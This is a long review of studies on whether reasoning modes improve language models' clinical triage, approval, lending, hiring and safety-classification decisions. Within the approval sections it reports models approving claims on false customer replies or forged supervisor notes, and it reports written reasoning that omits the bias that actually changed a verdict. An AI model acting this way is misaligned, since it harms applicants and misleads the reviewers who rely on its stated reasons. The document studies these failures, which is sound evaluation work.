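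Srirag and colleagues do not explain why the models failed to integrate the evidence, and they measured surprisal only with thinking off. With thinking on, four of the six models still agreed less with the correct levels at the end of the simulated conversations than after the opening turns. Step B may explain this, because many conversations contain something that sounds risky, and even the least urgent patients had some warning signs. The models put most patients at level 2 or 3, including many who belonged at 4 or 5, and they also rated level-1 patients as less urgent than they were. Writing out its reasoning gives a model more room to list warning signs but doesn't help it judge which ones matter. Mentioning diabetes is useful when a patient is sweating and has indigestion, but it could make a patient with a sprained ankle seem more urgent for no good reason.

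Taking a vote among the models would not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On the simulated conversations, they agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.7, well above their agreement with the correct triage levels.

### A larger study of real patients

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result for reasoning in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* They gave seven models the triage notes of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, and compared the models' triage levels with those the hospital's physicians had assigned.

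| Model | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 |

GPT-5 Thinking agreed with the physicians more than GPT-5 Instant did, and with so many patients the difference is not due to chance. But this difference, 0.082, is much smaller than the 0.209 gap between GPT-5 Thinking and DeepSeek, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of mode. GPT-5 Thinking was also better at choosing the right clinic, with a kappa of 0.416 against 0.229 for GPT-5 Instant.

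The comparison of modes is also loose. The researchers used the public versions of the models with default settings, and OpenAI built Instant and Thinking as separate models, so they differ in more than reasoning. The researchers used a single prompt to request a triage level, a clinic written in Greek capitals and a prediction about admission, all in a format a spreadsheet could read. They dropped invalid replies, which made up 2.1% of cases for GPT-5 Thinking and 9.6% for DeepSeek, so each model's score covers a slightly different set of patients. Claude Sonnet 4's kappa is also inconsistent, at about 0.467 in the abstract and 0.402 in the results section.

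GPT-5 Instant did badly on every task and caught fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted. It may have struggled with this prompt in particular. If so, the study is better evidence about one weak product than about direct answers in general.

### Reading patient records

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from real clinical text in nine languages. They gave each model one prompt that asked for the answer alone and another that asked for step-by-step reasoning first. The reasoning prompt lowered the average score of 82 models. Of the 13 that improved, ten gained less than a point. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model with the answer-only prompt, fell from 44.8 to 43.3. Weaker models tended to lose a larger share of their score. The researchers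 tried four other pairs of prompts on four models, and reasoning lowered the scores each time.

For each model and task, they sorted the cases into ten groups by the length of the reasoning and compared reasoned and direct answers within each group. The relative loss from reasoning grew with length, from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o. Direct answers also did worse on the cases with long reasoning, which inflates the relative loss. A 5-point drop is a 10% loss from a score of 50 but a 17% loss from a score of 30.

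Wu and colleagues used software to pick out the medical concepts in each record and in the reasoning about it. When the two shared more concepts, scores were higher and the loss was smaller. On three difficult tasks that involved predicting deaths and diagnosing diseases, a judge model found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains of thought and about a quarter of those from two open models with 70 to 72 billion weights. A clinical expert who reviewed some of the chains found cases where a model had treated a past illness as a current one. These findings are correlational, so they do not prove that shorter or better-grounded reasoning would have removed the loss.

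There are several reasons not to apply the result directly to judgement. Many of the 87 tasks ask a model to extract names or events, assign codes or write summaries. For summaries and written answers, the score measures word overlap with a reference text, so a correct answer in different words can lose points. The headline figures average all the tasks, so they do not show how reasoning affected diagnosis alone. Some models often failed to give a valid reply after reasoning, which probably accounts for part of their loss. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

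The most important limitation is that many of the listed models have built-in thinking. These models reasoned even when the prompt asked only for an answer, so the reasoning prompt added a second round of reasoning. Comparing Qwen3's scores with thinking on and off makes it possible to separate built-in reasoning from prompted reasoning. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Thinking off, answer only | Thinking off, step-by-step prompt | Thinking on, answer only |
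|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 |

Prompted reasoning lowered the score of each of these models, and thinking mode raised it. Thinking mode also raised the scores of all eight sizes of Qwen3, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. The finding that a chain of thought lowers scores therefore applies to prompted reasoning, while these tests suggest a modest gain from reasoning learned in training.

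*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) compared a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without thinking on 301 questions that clinicians had written about real patient records. The questions were sorted by the number of steps they require. A one-step question asks for a single fact, such as the patient's allergies, while a four-step question might ask for a summary of every specialist's advice and a list of what nobody has followed up. Without thinking, the model answered 30.6% of the one-step questions and 17.6% of the four-step questions correctly. With thinking, it answered 34.2% and 19.6% correctly. Overall accuracy rose from 24.6% to 26.6%, a difference of about six questions, which could easily be chance.

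Scores declined about as steeply with thinking as without it, although thinking should help most when a question needs several steps. One reason may be that the model thought very little, averaging 70 tokens on one-step questions and 136 on four-step ones. It also saw only 8,000 characters of each record, and its most common failure was to leave the question unanswered. Basu found that four times as much text didn't improve the answers, but even that may be a small part of a long record. These scores are too low to show how thinking affects a model that has the evidence it needs.

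Basu also told the model to work through four set steps in writing. Accuracy was lower, at 19.3%, and failures to answer rose from 58.8% to 76.1%, but answers containing invented facts fell from 9.6% to 0.3%. For some uses, fewer invented facts would be worth the loss of accuracy, because a nurse who gets no answer about a patient's allergies will look them up, but she might act on an invented answer.

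### Consistency across repeated answers

A model can be fairly accurate on average and still give different verdicts on the same patient. Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi (2026), in *Can reasoning LLMs enhance clinical document classification?*, asked eight models whether each of 3,000 hospital discharge summaries supported a given diagnosis code, which half of them did. Each model judged every summary three times, and the majority verdict counted as its answer. The four models trained to reason averaged 71% accuracy, and the other four averaged 68%. But the reasoning models gave the same verdict all three times on 84% of the summaries, compared with 91% for the others.

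A chain of thought gives two runs more chances to diverge. At the default settings, the software picks each token partly at random, and an early difference in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion. Turning off this randomness would probably make both groups more consistent.

The study mostly compares different models, so its three-point gain may not come from reasoning. The most closely matched pair is Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 72% accuracy, and its Thinking version, with 75%. The models never read the original summaries, because software had first turned them into lists of medical terms. A model can also look consistent because it favours one answer, and GPT-4o Mini may have favoured "no". It was right on 64% of the summaries, but its F1 score, which combines the share of true diagnoses it caught with the share of its positive verdicts that were correct, was only 47%. These figures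 imply that it caught about a third of the true diagnoses.

In *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (July 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a consistency of 0.965 across repeated runs but sent 28.6% of the 3,145 cases to the wrong specialty.

Triage often means deciding which of two patients to see first, which creates another kind of inconsistency. Suppose a model puts Anna ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carla, and Carla ahead of Anna. No order of treatment fits all three verdicts. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted such loops with a measure called the coefficient of consistency:

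ζ = 1 − (loops found) / (largest possible number of loops)

Five patients can form at most five loops, so one loop gives ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Pokharel and colleagues separately measured how much a model's ranking changed from one run to the next. Llama had the fewest loops and Qwen had the most stable rankings, both in emergency triage and in allocating help to homeless people. An emergency department would need to check both measures, because a model with no loops could still give a different order each time. The study did not compare thinking with direct answers, so it remains unknown whether reasoning reduces loops.

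### Why the findings conflict

Newer comparisons within one model family also give mixed results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or, for anaesthetic risk, the percentage of exact matches with specialists.

| Task | Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology questions based on guidelines | GPT-5 | 88.5 | 96.5 |
| Rating a patient's risk before an anaesthetic | GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 68.8 |
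| Choosing a specialty for a rare disease | Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | 66.7 |
| Choosing a specialty for a rare disease | Qwen3-30B | 69.3 | 43.8 |

*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (August 2026) discusses the studies behind the first two rows. In its own test on internal medicine questions, thinking brought a small gain. The results in the first two rows fit the pattern from the previous section, since following a guideline means applying stated rules, while rating anaesthetic risk is closer to forming an overall impression.

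The Qwen3 rows, from the rare-disease study, show that the result can also depend on how developers trained each version. The two sizes scored almost the same without thinking, but thinking lowered the smaller one's score by 25 points and the larger one's by 3. Medical training can also increase the benefit of thinking. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Gemma-4-31B scored 0.85 points higher with thinking on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations that graders mark against doctors' criteria. Training separate thinking and non-thinking versions on medical data widened the gap to 9.61 points. On four multiple-choice tests, however, the training helped only the non-thinking version. Developers have also trained small models specifically for triage.

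The kind of reasoning also matters. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, from April 2026, tested prompts based on how people make decisions in practice. With a default prompt, models recognised only 13.4% of the cases in which people could safely look after themselves, because they usually recommended more care than necessary. A prompt based on how experts recognise familiar situations raised this to 29.8%. Recognition of emergencies fell from 100% to 98%, though the test had only two emergency cases, which the models judged many times. In the study by Srirag and colleagues, a prompt to extract facts and make a plan usually lowered agreement.

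Local rules can matter more than reasoning, as the results with the refusal checklist in the previous section also suggested. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested two versions of a system using DeepSeek-V3 on 236 patients at a Hong Kong hospital. Both versions reasoned through the same structure, but one also looked up the local triage guidelines and similar past cases. The lookup raised weighted kappa from 0.801 to 0.902, compared with 0.887 between two experienced nurses. It also raised accuracy from 54% to 80% and cut the share of patients placed in too urgent a group from 28.8% to 12.7%. No change in thinking mode produced a gain this large on the simulated triage conversations.

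Biases in the reference verdicts also make the results harder to interpret. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, set to medium reasoning, pairs of children and asked which one was more urgent. It was right 89% of the time when an infant was more urgent than an adolescent, and 52% of the time when the adolescent was more urgent. Clinicians also tend to overrate the urgency of younger children, so measuring the model against the reference levels probably understates its bias.

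Wong and Wong checked the urgency levels of 226 patients against what later happened to them. Of the 130 who needed substantial treatment, admission or emergency care, the hospital's nurses had placed 117 in the three most urgent levels, and the system with guidelines and past cases placed 124 there. Neither Srirag and colleagues nor Nedos and colleagues tested their urgency levels this way.

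## Does reasoning improve approval decisions, and do the written reasons explain them?

Approvals usually have written criteria and often involve a sum of money, so they give a model more to check step by step than most judgements do. In tests on refund and claim requests, reasoning cut wrong approvals in three of four model families and increased them in the fourth. The written reasons don't always show what drove a decision. In tests on loan applications, the wording changed some verdicts, but the models' reasoning almost never mentioned it.

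### The parts of an approval

To decide the invented laptop claim, an assessor establishes the facts, applies each criterion, combines the results and, if the claim succeeds, works out the payment. Most of the facts, such as the older corrosion under the keys, are stated in the file. The assessor has to derive others, such as a policy's end date when the file gives only its start date and length. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026), a paper on automating the decision to insure someone, describes a single model call as simple and fast but liable to miss violations that depend on a derived fact.

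The criteria don't depend on each other, so a model can judge them in parallel. One criterion may still contain a short chain of its own. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of insurance claims, includes a worked example in which an exclusion blocks payment only if

condition present AND it caused the loss AND the clause is valid AND no exception applies

Suppose the laptop policy excludes wear. The laptop has corrosion, but the exclusion applies only if the corrosion, rather than the coffee, stopped it working. A quick reader could see "corrosion" and treat the claim as excluded without checking what caused the failure.

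Calculating the payment is the part that depends most on doing steps in order. Suppose the repair costs $640, including $150 for parts that the corrosion had already damaged, the customer pays the first $100, and the policy pays at most $500. The insurer owes 640 − 150 − 100 = $390. If the assessor decides that the coffee did all the damage, the sum becomes 640 − 100 = $540, which the limit reduces to $500. So the assessor has to decide what the corrosion damaged before calculating the amount, and apply the limit last.

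### How errors build up in insurance claims

*InsClaimBench* follows this chain through 3,780 synthetic claims in motor, property and health insurance. Claims experts and language models broke policies and laws into small true-or-false rules, which gave 86,656 judgements, about 23 per claim. Fixed formulas combine these judgements to answer three larger questions: whether the contract covers this person at this time, what happened and what caused it, and whether the loss is covered or excluded. Further formulas then determine whether to pay and how much.

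Six models answered each question in a separate request. Four claims experts did the same for about a tenth of the claims. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models and for the experts.

| Question | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini-3.8-Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 95.5 | 94.6 | 91.5 | 94.0 |
| Every rule in the claim | 36.9 | 32.0 | 15.0 | 92.5 |
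| What happened and what caused it | 73.4 | 75.6 | 70.9 | 97.6 |
| Whether to pay | 80.1 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 96.8 |
| Whether to pay, and how much | 69.7 | 73.2 | 47.5 | 96.3 (amount only) |

Small error rates add up over the 23 rules in each claim. If GPT-5.6-Sol's errors were random, it would get every rule right in 0.9548²³, or about 35%, of claims, which is close to the 36.9% it achieved. The experts got every rule right in 92.5% of claims, which is harder to interpret because they were slightly less accurate than GPT-5.6-Sol on single rules. Both results are possible only if the experts misjudged roughly four-fifths of the rules in the few claims where they made any errors. The experts also had the text of the rules when they decided whether to pay, and the models did not, so the gap between 80% and 97% probably overstates the difference in ability.

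GPT-5.6-Sol judged at least one rule wrongly but still reached the right decision in 48% of claims, and Kimi-K2.6 did so in 67%. One failed condition is enough to deny a claim, so an error on another condition often doesn't change the decision. In 2–5% of claims, a model judged every rule correctly but made the wrong decision. Software that combined the rule verdicts would have corrected those cases, but it would also have acted on the wrong verdicts, and *InsClaimBench* does not measure the net effect.

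The benchmark also contains pairs of claims that differ in a few selected facts. In some pairs, the change should reverse the answer to one of the three larger questions. When a model answered the original correctly, it still got the changed version wrong in 29–40% of cases. An assessor has to reconsider a claim in the same way when a late letter shows that the laptop failed a week before the spill.

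*InsClaimBench* does not report whether the models had reasoning switched on, and it does not compare results with and without it. A model deciding whether to pay couldn't see its own verdicts on the rules, because the benchmark asked each question separately. Writing down those verdicts before deciding would be a chain of thought, and it might recover some of the loss. The payment amount is most likely to improve, since Qwen3.5-27B scored 27 points lower on decision and amount together than on the decision alone.

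### Approving on the customer's word

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, switched reasoning on and off in four model families. They wrote 130 requests to shops, insurers, universities and banks that should clearly be denied under the organisation's criteria. Each request met every criterion except one, where the organisation's verified records showed that something was missing, such as a receipt. The customer's note was labelled as unverified. The model gave its decision before a one-sentence reason, so with reasoning off it decided without reasoning step by step first.

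One claim was for a stand mixer and twelve plates broken by a falling kitchen cabinet, and the records contained no proof of ownership. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning on, denied it. The customer replied that a receipt was attached, although nothing was, and the model approved the claim. When the researchers added the same message to a fresh copy of the claim, the model denied it.

The table gives wrong approvals as percentages. In the third column, the customer's note contained no relevant facts. In the fourth, the customer answered a denial by making up the missing fact. The last column shows the same situation, except that the model's instructions included a warning that everything the customer writes is unverified.

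| Model | Reasoning | Neutral note | False reply to a denial | False reply, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Off | 14.4 | 85.4 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | On | 0.3 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Off | 5.6 | 36.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | On | 0.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 0.5 | 44.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On | 0.0 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | Off | 5.9 | 80.3 | 58.7 |
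| Seed-2.0-Mini | On | 9.5 | 95.3 | 40.7 |

Reasoning helped DeepSeek most. Without it, the model approved one in seven of these requests even when the customer had claimed nothing useful. Seed did worse with reasoning when shown a forged note from a supervisor, approving 42.1% of requests, compared with 3.6% without reasoning. Reasoning evidently doesn't help if the model uses it to build on a claim it should have ignored.

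The warning helped more than reasoning did in the two model families that allow the comparison and responded well to the warning. Haiku approved 0.9% of the false replies with the warning and no reasoning, compared with 22.4% with reasoning and no warning. Similarly, a checklist for judging refusals helped more than thinking did in the earlier result.

However, the warning also reduced approvals when the verified records did confirm the missing item. Haiku without reasoning approved 76.7% of these requests with the warning and 86.2% without it. When an earlier reply had promised to consider any additional information, DeepSeek without reasoning approved 45.3% of the false claims despite the warning, while DeepSeek with reasoning approved none.

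GPT-6.1-Sol, which always reasons, approved none of the 130 requests under any tactic, but it had helped to select the requests by labelling them.

These requests are each missing one item and can be answered mechanically, so they test whether a model follows the records rather than how it applies a loose criterion such as reasonable care. The improvement in three families therefore supports using reasoning for the factual part of the laptop claim, for instance when the customer says she reported the damage earlier than the file shows.

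### The same application under different names

*AgentFairBench* tests whether reasoning changes how much a model's decisions depend on a person's apparent race and gender. Morla and colleagues wrote synthetic profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile had six versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. One prompt told the model to decide directly, and another told it to reason step by step first. A control prompt was as long as the reasoning prompt but asked only for a procedure.

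The table shows the percentage of profiles for which the decision changed when another name replaced a white man's name. Each figure is for the group with the most changes.

| Model and task | Decide directly | Longer prompt, no reasoning | Reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, hiring | 16.7 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Claude Haiku, lending | 8.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Claude Haiku, triage | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
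| Llama 3.1 8B, hiring | 4.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lending | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, triage | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Hiring had 24 profiles and the other tasks had 12, so 8.3% in lending is a single profile. Reasoning made no consistent difference.

The models also gave scores, which vary between identical calls. Even if names have no effect, the spread among six scores averages about 2.25 times the difference between two. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared these two quantities and mistook the ratio for bias. In a like-for-like comparison on hiring, the spread of Haiku's scores across names was 0.98 times the spread expected from repeated calls when Haiku decided directly, and 1.02 times when it was told to reason.

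When Llama made hiring decisions directly, its scores differed slightly but reliably between groups, with white men's names scoring lowest. The difference was no longer reliable when the prompt asked for reasoning. The control prompt, which didn't ask for reasoning, had the same effect, so the change may not be a benefit of reasoning.

The profiles have no correct decisions, so *AgentFairBench* does not measure accuracy. The required reply had fields for a decision and a score but none for text, and it is unconfirmed whether the models wrote out any reasoning when told to.

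### The gap in evidence from real records

None of these studies has all three things needed to measure how much reasoning improves approval decisions: real applications, a reliable verdict for each, and results from the same model with and without reasoning.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the fast decision model Jev with two models that reason, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 1,759 pairs of a CV and a job description. Each model rated a CV on seven criteria, and software combined the ratings into a score. The accuracy measure was the chance that a suitable CV would score higher than an unsuitable one, where guessing gives 0.5. Jev reached 0.632, Luna 0.647 and Sol 0.636, so the three performed about equally and none performed well.

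The models differed more in stability. On another set of CVs, the researchers ran each model seven times and measured how much of its usual five-person shortlist dropped out. The average was 2.9% for Jev, 18.3% for Sol and 29.6% for Luna, so a candidate's chances with Luna depended considerably on which run the employer used. But Jev and the GPT models differ in much more than reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

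*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) tested a task close to loan approval. It asked a model to predict whether borrowers would repay real loans from LendingClub, an online lending platform. A chain-of-thought prompt raised the share of variation that the predictions explained by 19%, from an implied figure of about 2.3% to 2.76%. Both figures are very small. The task also differs from approval, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

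*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 mortgage applications that American lenders had denied. Four small models judged each application twice, once with its actual neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same city area. The applicant's finances stayed the same. For applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones. The models gave a decision and then chose reasons from a standard list. No version of the test let them reason first, so the results don't show whether reasoning would have narrowed that gap.

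| Study | Real records | Same model with and without reasoning | Right answer known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InsClaimBench* | No | No | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Morla and colleagues | No | By prompt only | No |
| Ul Haq and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, from labels |
| *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* | Yes | By prompt only | Repayment only |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes | No | Only the lender's denial |

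### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the verdict

Reasoning written before a verdict may not have produced it, since a model can settle on an answer early and keep writing. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for details that changed models' decisions but didn't appear in their reasoning. They tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications.

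The researchers had a language model read 30 applications and suggest details that might sway a decision. They then produced two versions of each application that differed in one such detail, for instance formal or casual wording. The tested model reasoned step by step about each version and approved or rejected it. For pairs with different verdicts, another model checked whether the reasoning cited the detail as a justification. The table shows some of the results for loans.

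| Change to the application | Model | Rise in approvals (points) | Flipped cases in which the reasoning cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless instead of error-filled English | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Formal instead of casual wording | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Minority instead of majority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Minority instead of majority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |

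In one pair, a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 asked for $3,064. Gemma 3 12B rejected the version with grammatical errors, saying her credit score was too low, and approved the flawless version, saying her debts were small relative to her income, although both reasons applied to both versions. In another pair, Claude Sonnet 4 treated a janitor's stated income of $156,564 as a sign of possible fraud when the application called him Caucasian, and as a strength when it called him African American.

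The 1.0% figure does not measure how often reasoning leaves out a real cause, because Arcuschin and colleagues were searching for omissions and discarded any detail that the reasoning cited in more than 30% of flipped cases. Many other details changed decisions and did appear in the reasoning.

Some verdicts would also have flipped without any change to the application. The two versions received different verdicts in 5–20% of pairs. If the figure for Gemma 3 12B was 10%, a net rise of 3.5 points means that 6.75% of pairs flipped towards the flawless version and 3.25% flipped the other way. Better English would then account for about a third of the flips. If the written reasoning reflected what caused the verdicts, it should have mentioned the English in about a third of the flipped cases, but it did so in one in a hundred.

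The models in this study always reasoned, so the study doesn't show whether direct answers would have been less affected. Evidence from hiring studies is mixed on whether reasoning reduces bias. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, an earlier study by Karvonen and Marks used the same résumés and found that a chain of thought reduced the effect of race and gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained hints such as hobbies and languages, and found that asking for explanations may amplify bias.

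### What written reasons are worth to a reviewer or an applicant

An incomplete reason can still expose a mistake. When Haiku approved the claim for the mixer and plates, it wrote that the customer "has now supplied a store receipt". The model wrote this after making its decision, but anyone who opened the file would see that there was no receipt. One finance-trained model in the mortgage study often cited applicants' credit history, which the prompt did not contain. It did so in 52.6% of denials for mostly Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of denials for the matched white ones. A loan officer could catch the invented credit history in a single file, but would need many files to see the difference between neighbourhoods.

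A reviewer cannot check a cause that the reasons leave out. An officer who reads that the dental hygienist's credit score is too low will look it up, find that it is low, and probably trust the rejection more than they should. The explanation could also mislead the applicant, who might spend a year improving her credit score when correcting her grammar might have been enough.

Regulation B, a US federal fair-lending rule, requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons for a denial. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model can treat neighbourhoods almost equally in its decisions and still fail this requirement. Mistral-7B denied nearly the same share of the mostly Hispanic and matched white versions of the New York applications. But it gave "Other" as a reason, which an applicant can't correct or dispute, in 51.3% of denials for the Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% for the white ones.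 Telling the models to comply with fair-lending law made this worse. With that instruction, Qwen2.5-7B gave "Other" in 68.1% of denials for mostly Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, compared with 41.7% for the white versions.

Finding a hidden cause takes a different test, which doesn't need written reasons. An auditor can change one detail in an application, run it again and compare the verdicts, repeating this over many cases. Direct answers are cheap enough to do this on a large scale. Auditors can also estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) did this for loan decisions and found that the loan's ID number influenced most of the decisions on its American data.

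An organisation can also get reasons without a chain of thought by asking the model for a separate verdict on each criterion and letting software combine them, as Ul Haq and colleagues did with CVs. If the software denies the laptop claim because the model answered "no" on reasonable care, that answer caused the denial. This doesn't explain why the model answered "no", and the customer's grammar might have influenced that answer too. But she would know which finding to contest, and she could reply with a photograph showing how small the café table was. The company could reserve slower, step-by-step reasoning for the criteria in doubt.

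## What does reasoning do to confidence and false alarms?

Reasoning first often raises a classifier's average accuracy a little. But in tests on harmful messages and unsupported answers, it made classifiers much worse at catching bad cases when false alarms had to be very rare. Both can be true because average accuracy describes a classifier at one setting, and organisations often run it at another.

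### Scores and thresholds

A classifier that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" fixes the balance between missed cases and false alarms, while one that outputs a score lets the organisation choose it. The usual score for a language model is the one from the first section, the probability of the label "harmful" divided by the total probability of both labels. The system flags every message whose score reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

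Suppose five harmful messages score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless ones score 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.85 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Each row is an operating point, which combines a recall with a false positive rate. The available operating points depend only on the order of the scores. If we squared every score, we could change the threshold to flag exactly the same messages. A common summary of the order is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. Here the harmful message scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84.

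A service that screens millions of ordinary messages would block too many customers if it used the first two rows. Such services often need a false positive rate below 1%. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is a poor guide to how many harmful messages a classifier would still catch at that rate.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared direct and reasoned verdicts at such strict thresholds on two tasks. Safety detection means judging whether a user's prompt or a model's reply is unsafe, and hallucination detection means judging whether the source document supports an answer. The paper used nine test sets for safety and six for hallucination. The models included five general ones, three trained to reason, and several that developers had trained further for one of the two tasks.

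For a forced direct answer, the researchers wrote the start of the reply up to the label and read the probabilities of the two labels. For a reasoned answer, they let the model finish its reasoning, added the same text and read the probabilities in the same way. They then raised the threshold on each test set until the false positive rate was at most 1%.

The table gives averages in per cent. Lynx-8B is a model that its developers trained to detect hallucinations.

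| Task and model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoned | Recall at 1% false positives, direct | Same, reasoned | Recall at 5% false positives, direct | Same, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 | 62.6 | 46.0 |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 | 59.1 | 40.2 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 | 62.5 | 57.8 |
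| Hallucination, Lynx-8B | 71.9 | 83.0 | 46.5 | 35.4 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 65.6 | 69.1 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-32B | 81.7 | 83.8 | 51.0 | 32.6 | 64.1 | 65.4 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task, but lowered recall at the 1% limit in all 19. Extra training on safety data widened the gap between recall with and without reasoning. For Llama-3-8B, it raised recall without reasoning from 31.8% to 40.0% and cut recall with reasoning from 29.5% to 13.8%.

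Suppose a service uses the fine-tuned safety model to screen 10,000 messages, of which 200 are unsafe. At a 1% false positive rate, the model wrongly flags about 98 of the 9,800 safe messages, with or without reasoning. It catches about 80 of the unsafe messages when it answers directly and about 28 when it reasons first. So about 45% of the messages it flags would be unsafe when it answers directly, compared with 22% when it reasons first.

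Accuracy barely reflects this difference. At the strict threshold, it is 97.8% for direct answers and 97.3% for reasoned ones, and a program that never flagged anything would score 98%. The default threshold is no better for this service. At that threshold, the reasoning model caught 76.9% of unsafe cases but flagged 15.3% of safe ones, which would mean about 1,500 false alarms and 154 correct ones.

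Some test sets reverse the average result. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 documents, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers at the 1% limit when it reasoned and 26.6% when it didn't. With reasoning, its false alarm rate was only 2.4% even at the default threshold, so it missed few additional unsupported answers under the stricter limit. The estimates for small test sets are also rough. If a set has 400 safe cases, the limit allows four false alarms, so a few unusual cases determine the threshold.

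### How errors become confident

After reasoning, most of the fine-tuned safety model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, many scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the wrong verdicts tended to be among the less certain.

This matters because the highest-scoring safe cases determine how high a strict threshold must be. Suppose a service can tolerate ten false alarms among 1,000 harmless messages. If only ten harmless messages score above 0.70, the threshold can be 0.70, and the system catches a harmful message that scores 0.75. If reasoning pushes 40 harmless messages above 0.99, the threshold has to be even higher, perhaps 0.998, to exclude at least 30 of them, and the system misses a harmful message that scores 0.995.

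Extreme scores are harmful only if they put cases in the wrong order. Confident errors get scores in the same narrow range as correct verdicts, where the order depends on tiny differences that may mean very little. Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't change their order, so it cannot recover the lost recall.

Chegini and colleagues tracked this process in individual chains of thought by cutting the reasoning off after each token, asking for the label and recording the score. For one safe input, Llama-3-8B's probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average score for false alarms rose in the same way on both tasks. Part of that rise comes from selection, because the researchers looked only at safe cases that ended up flagged, whose scores must end above 0.5. But selection does not explain why the scores ended close to certainty.

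Reasoning also corrects many errors. On the safety sets, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe cases when it answered directly. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and added 63 new false alarms. This is a large improvement at the default threshold, but the remaining false alarms are hard to distinguish from correct flags.

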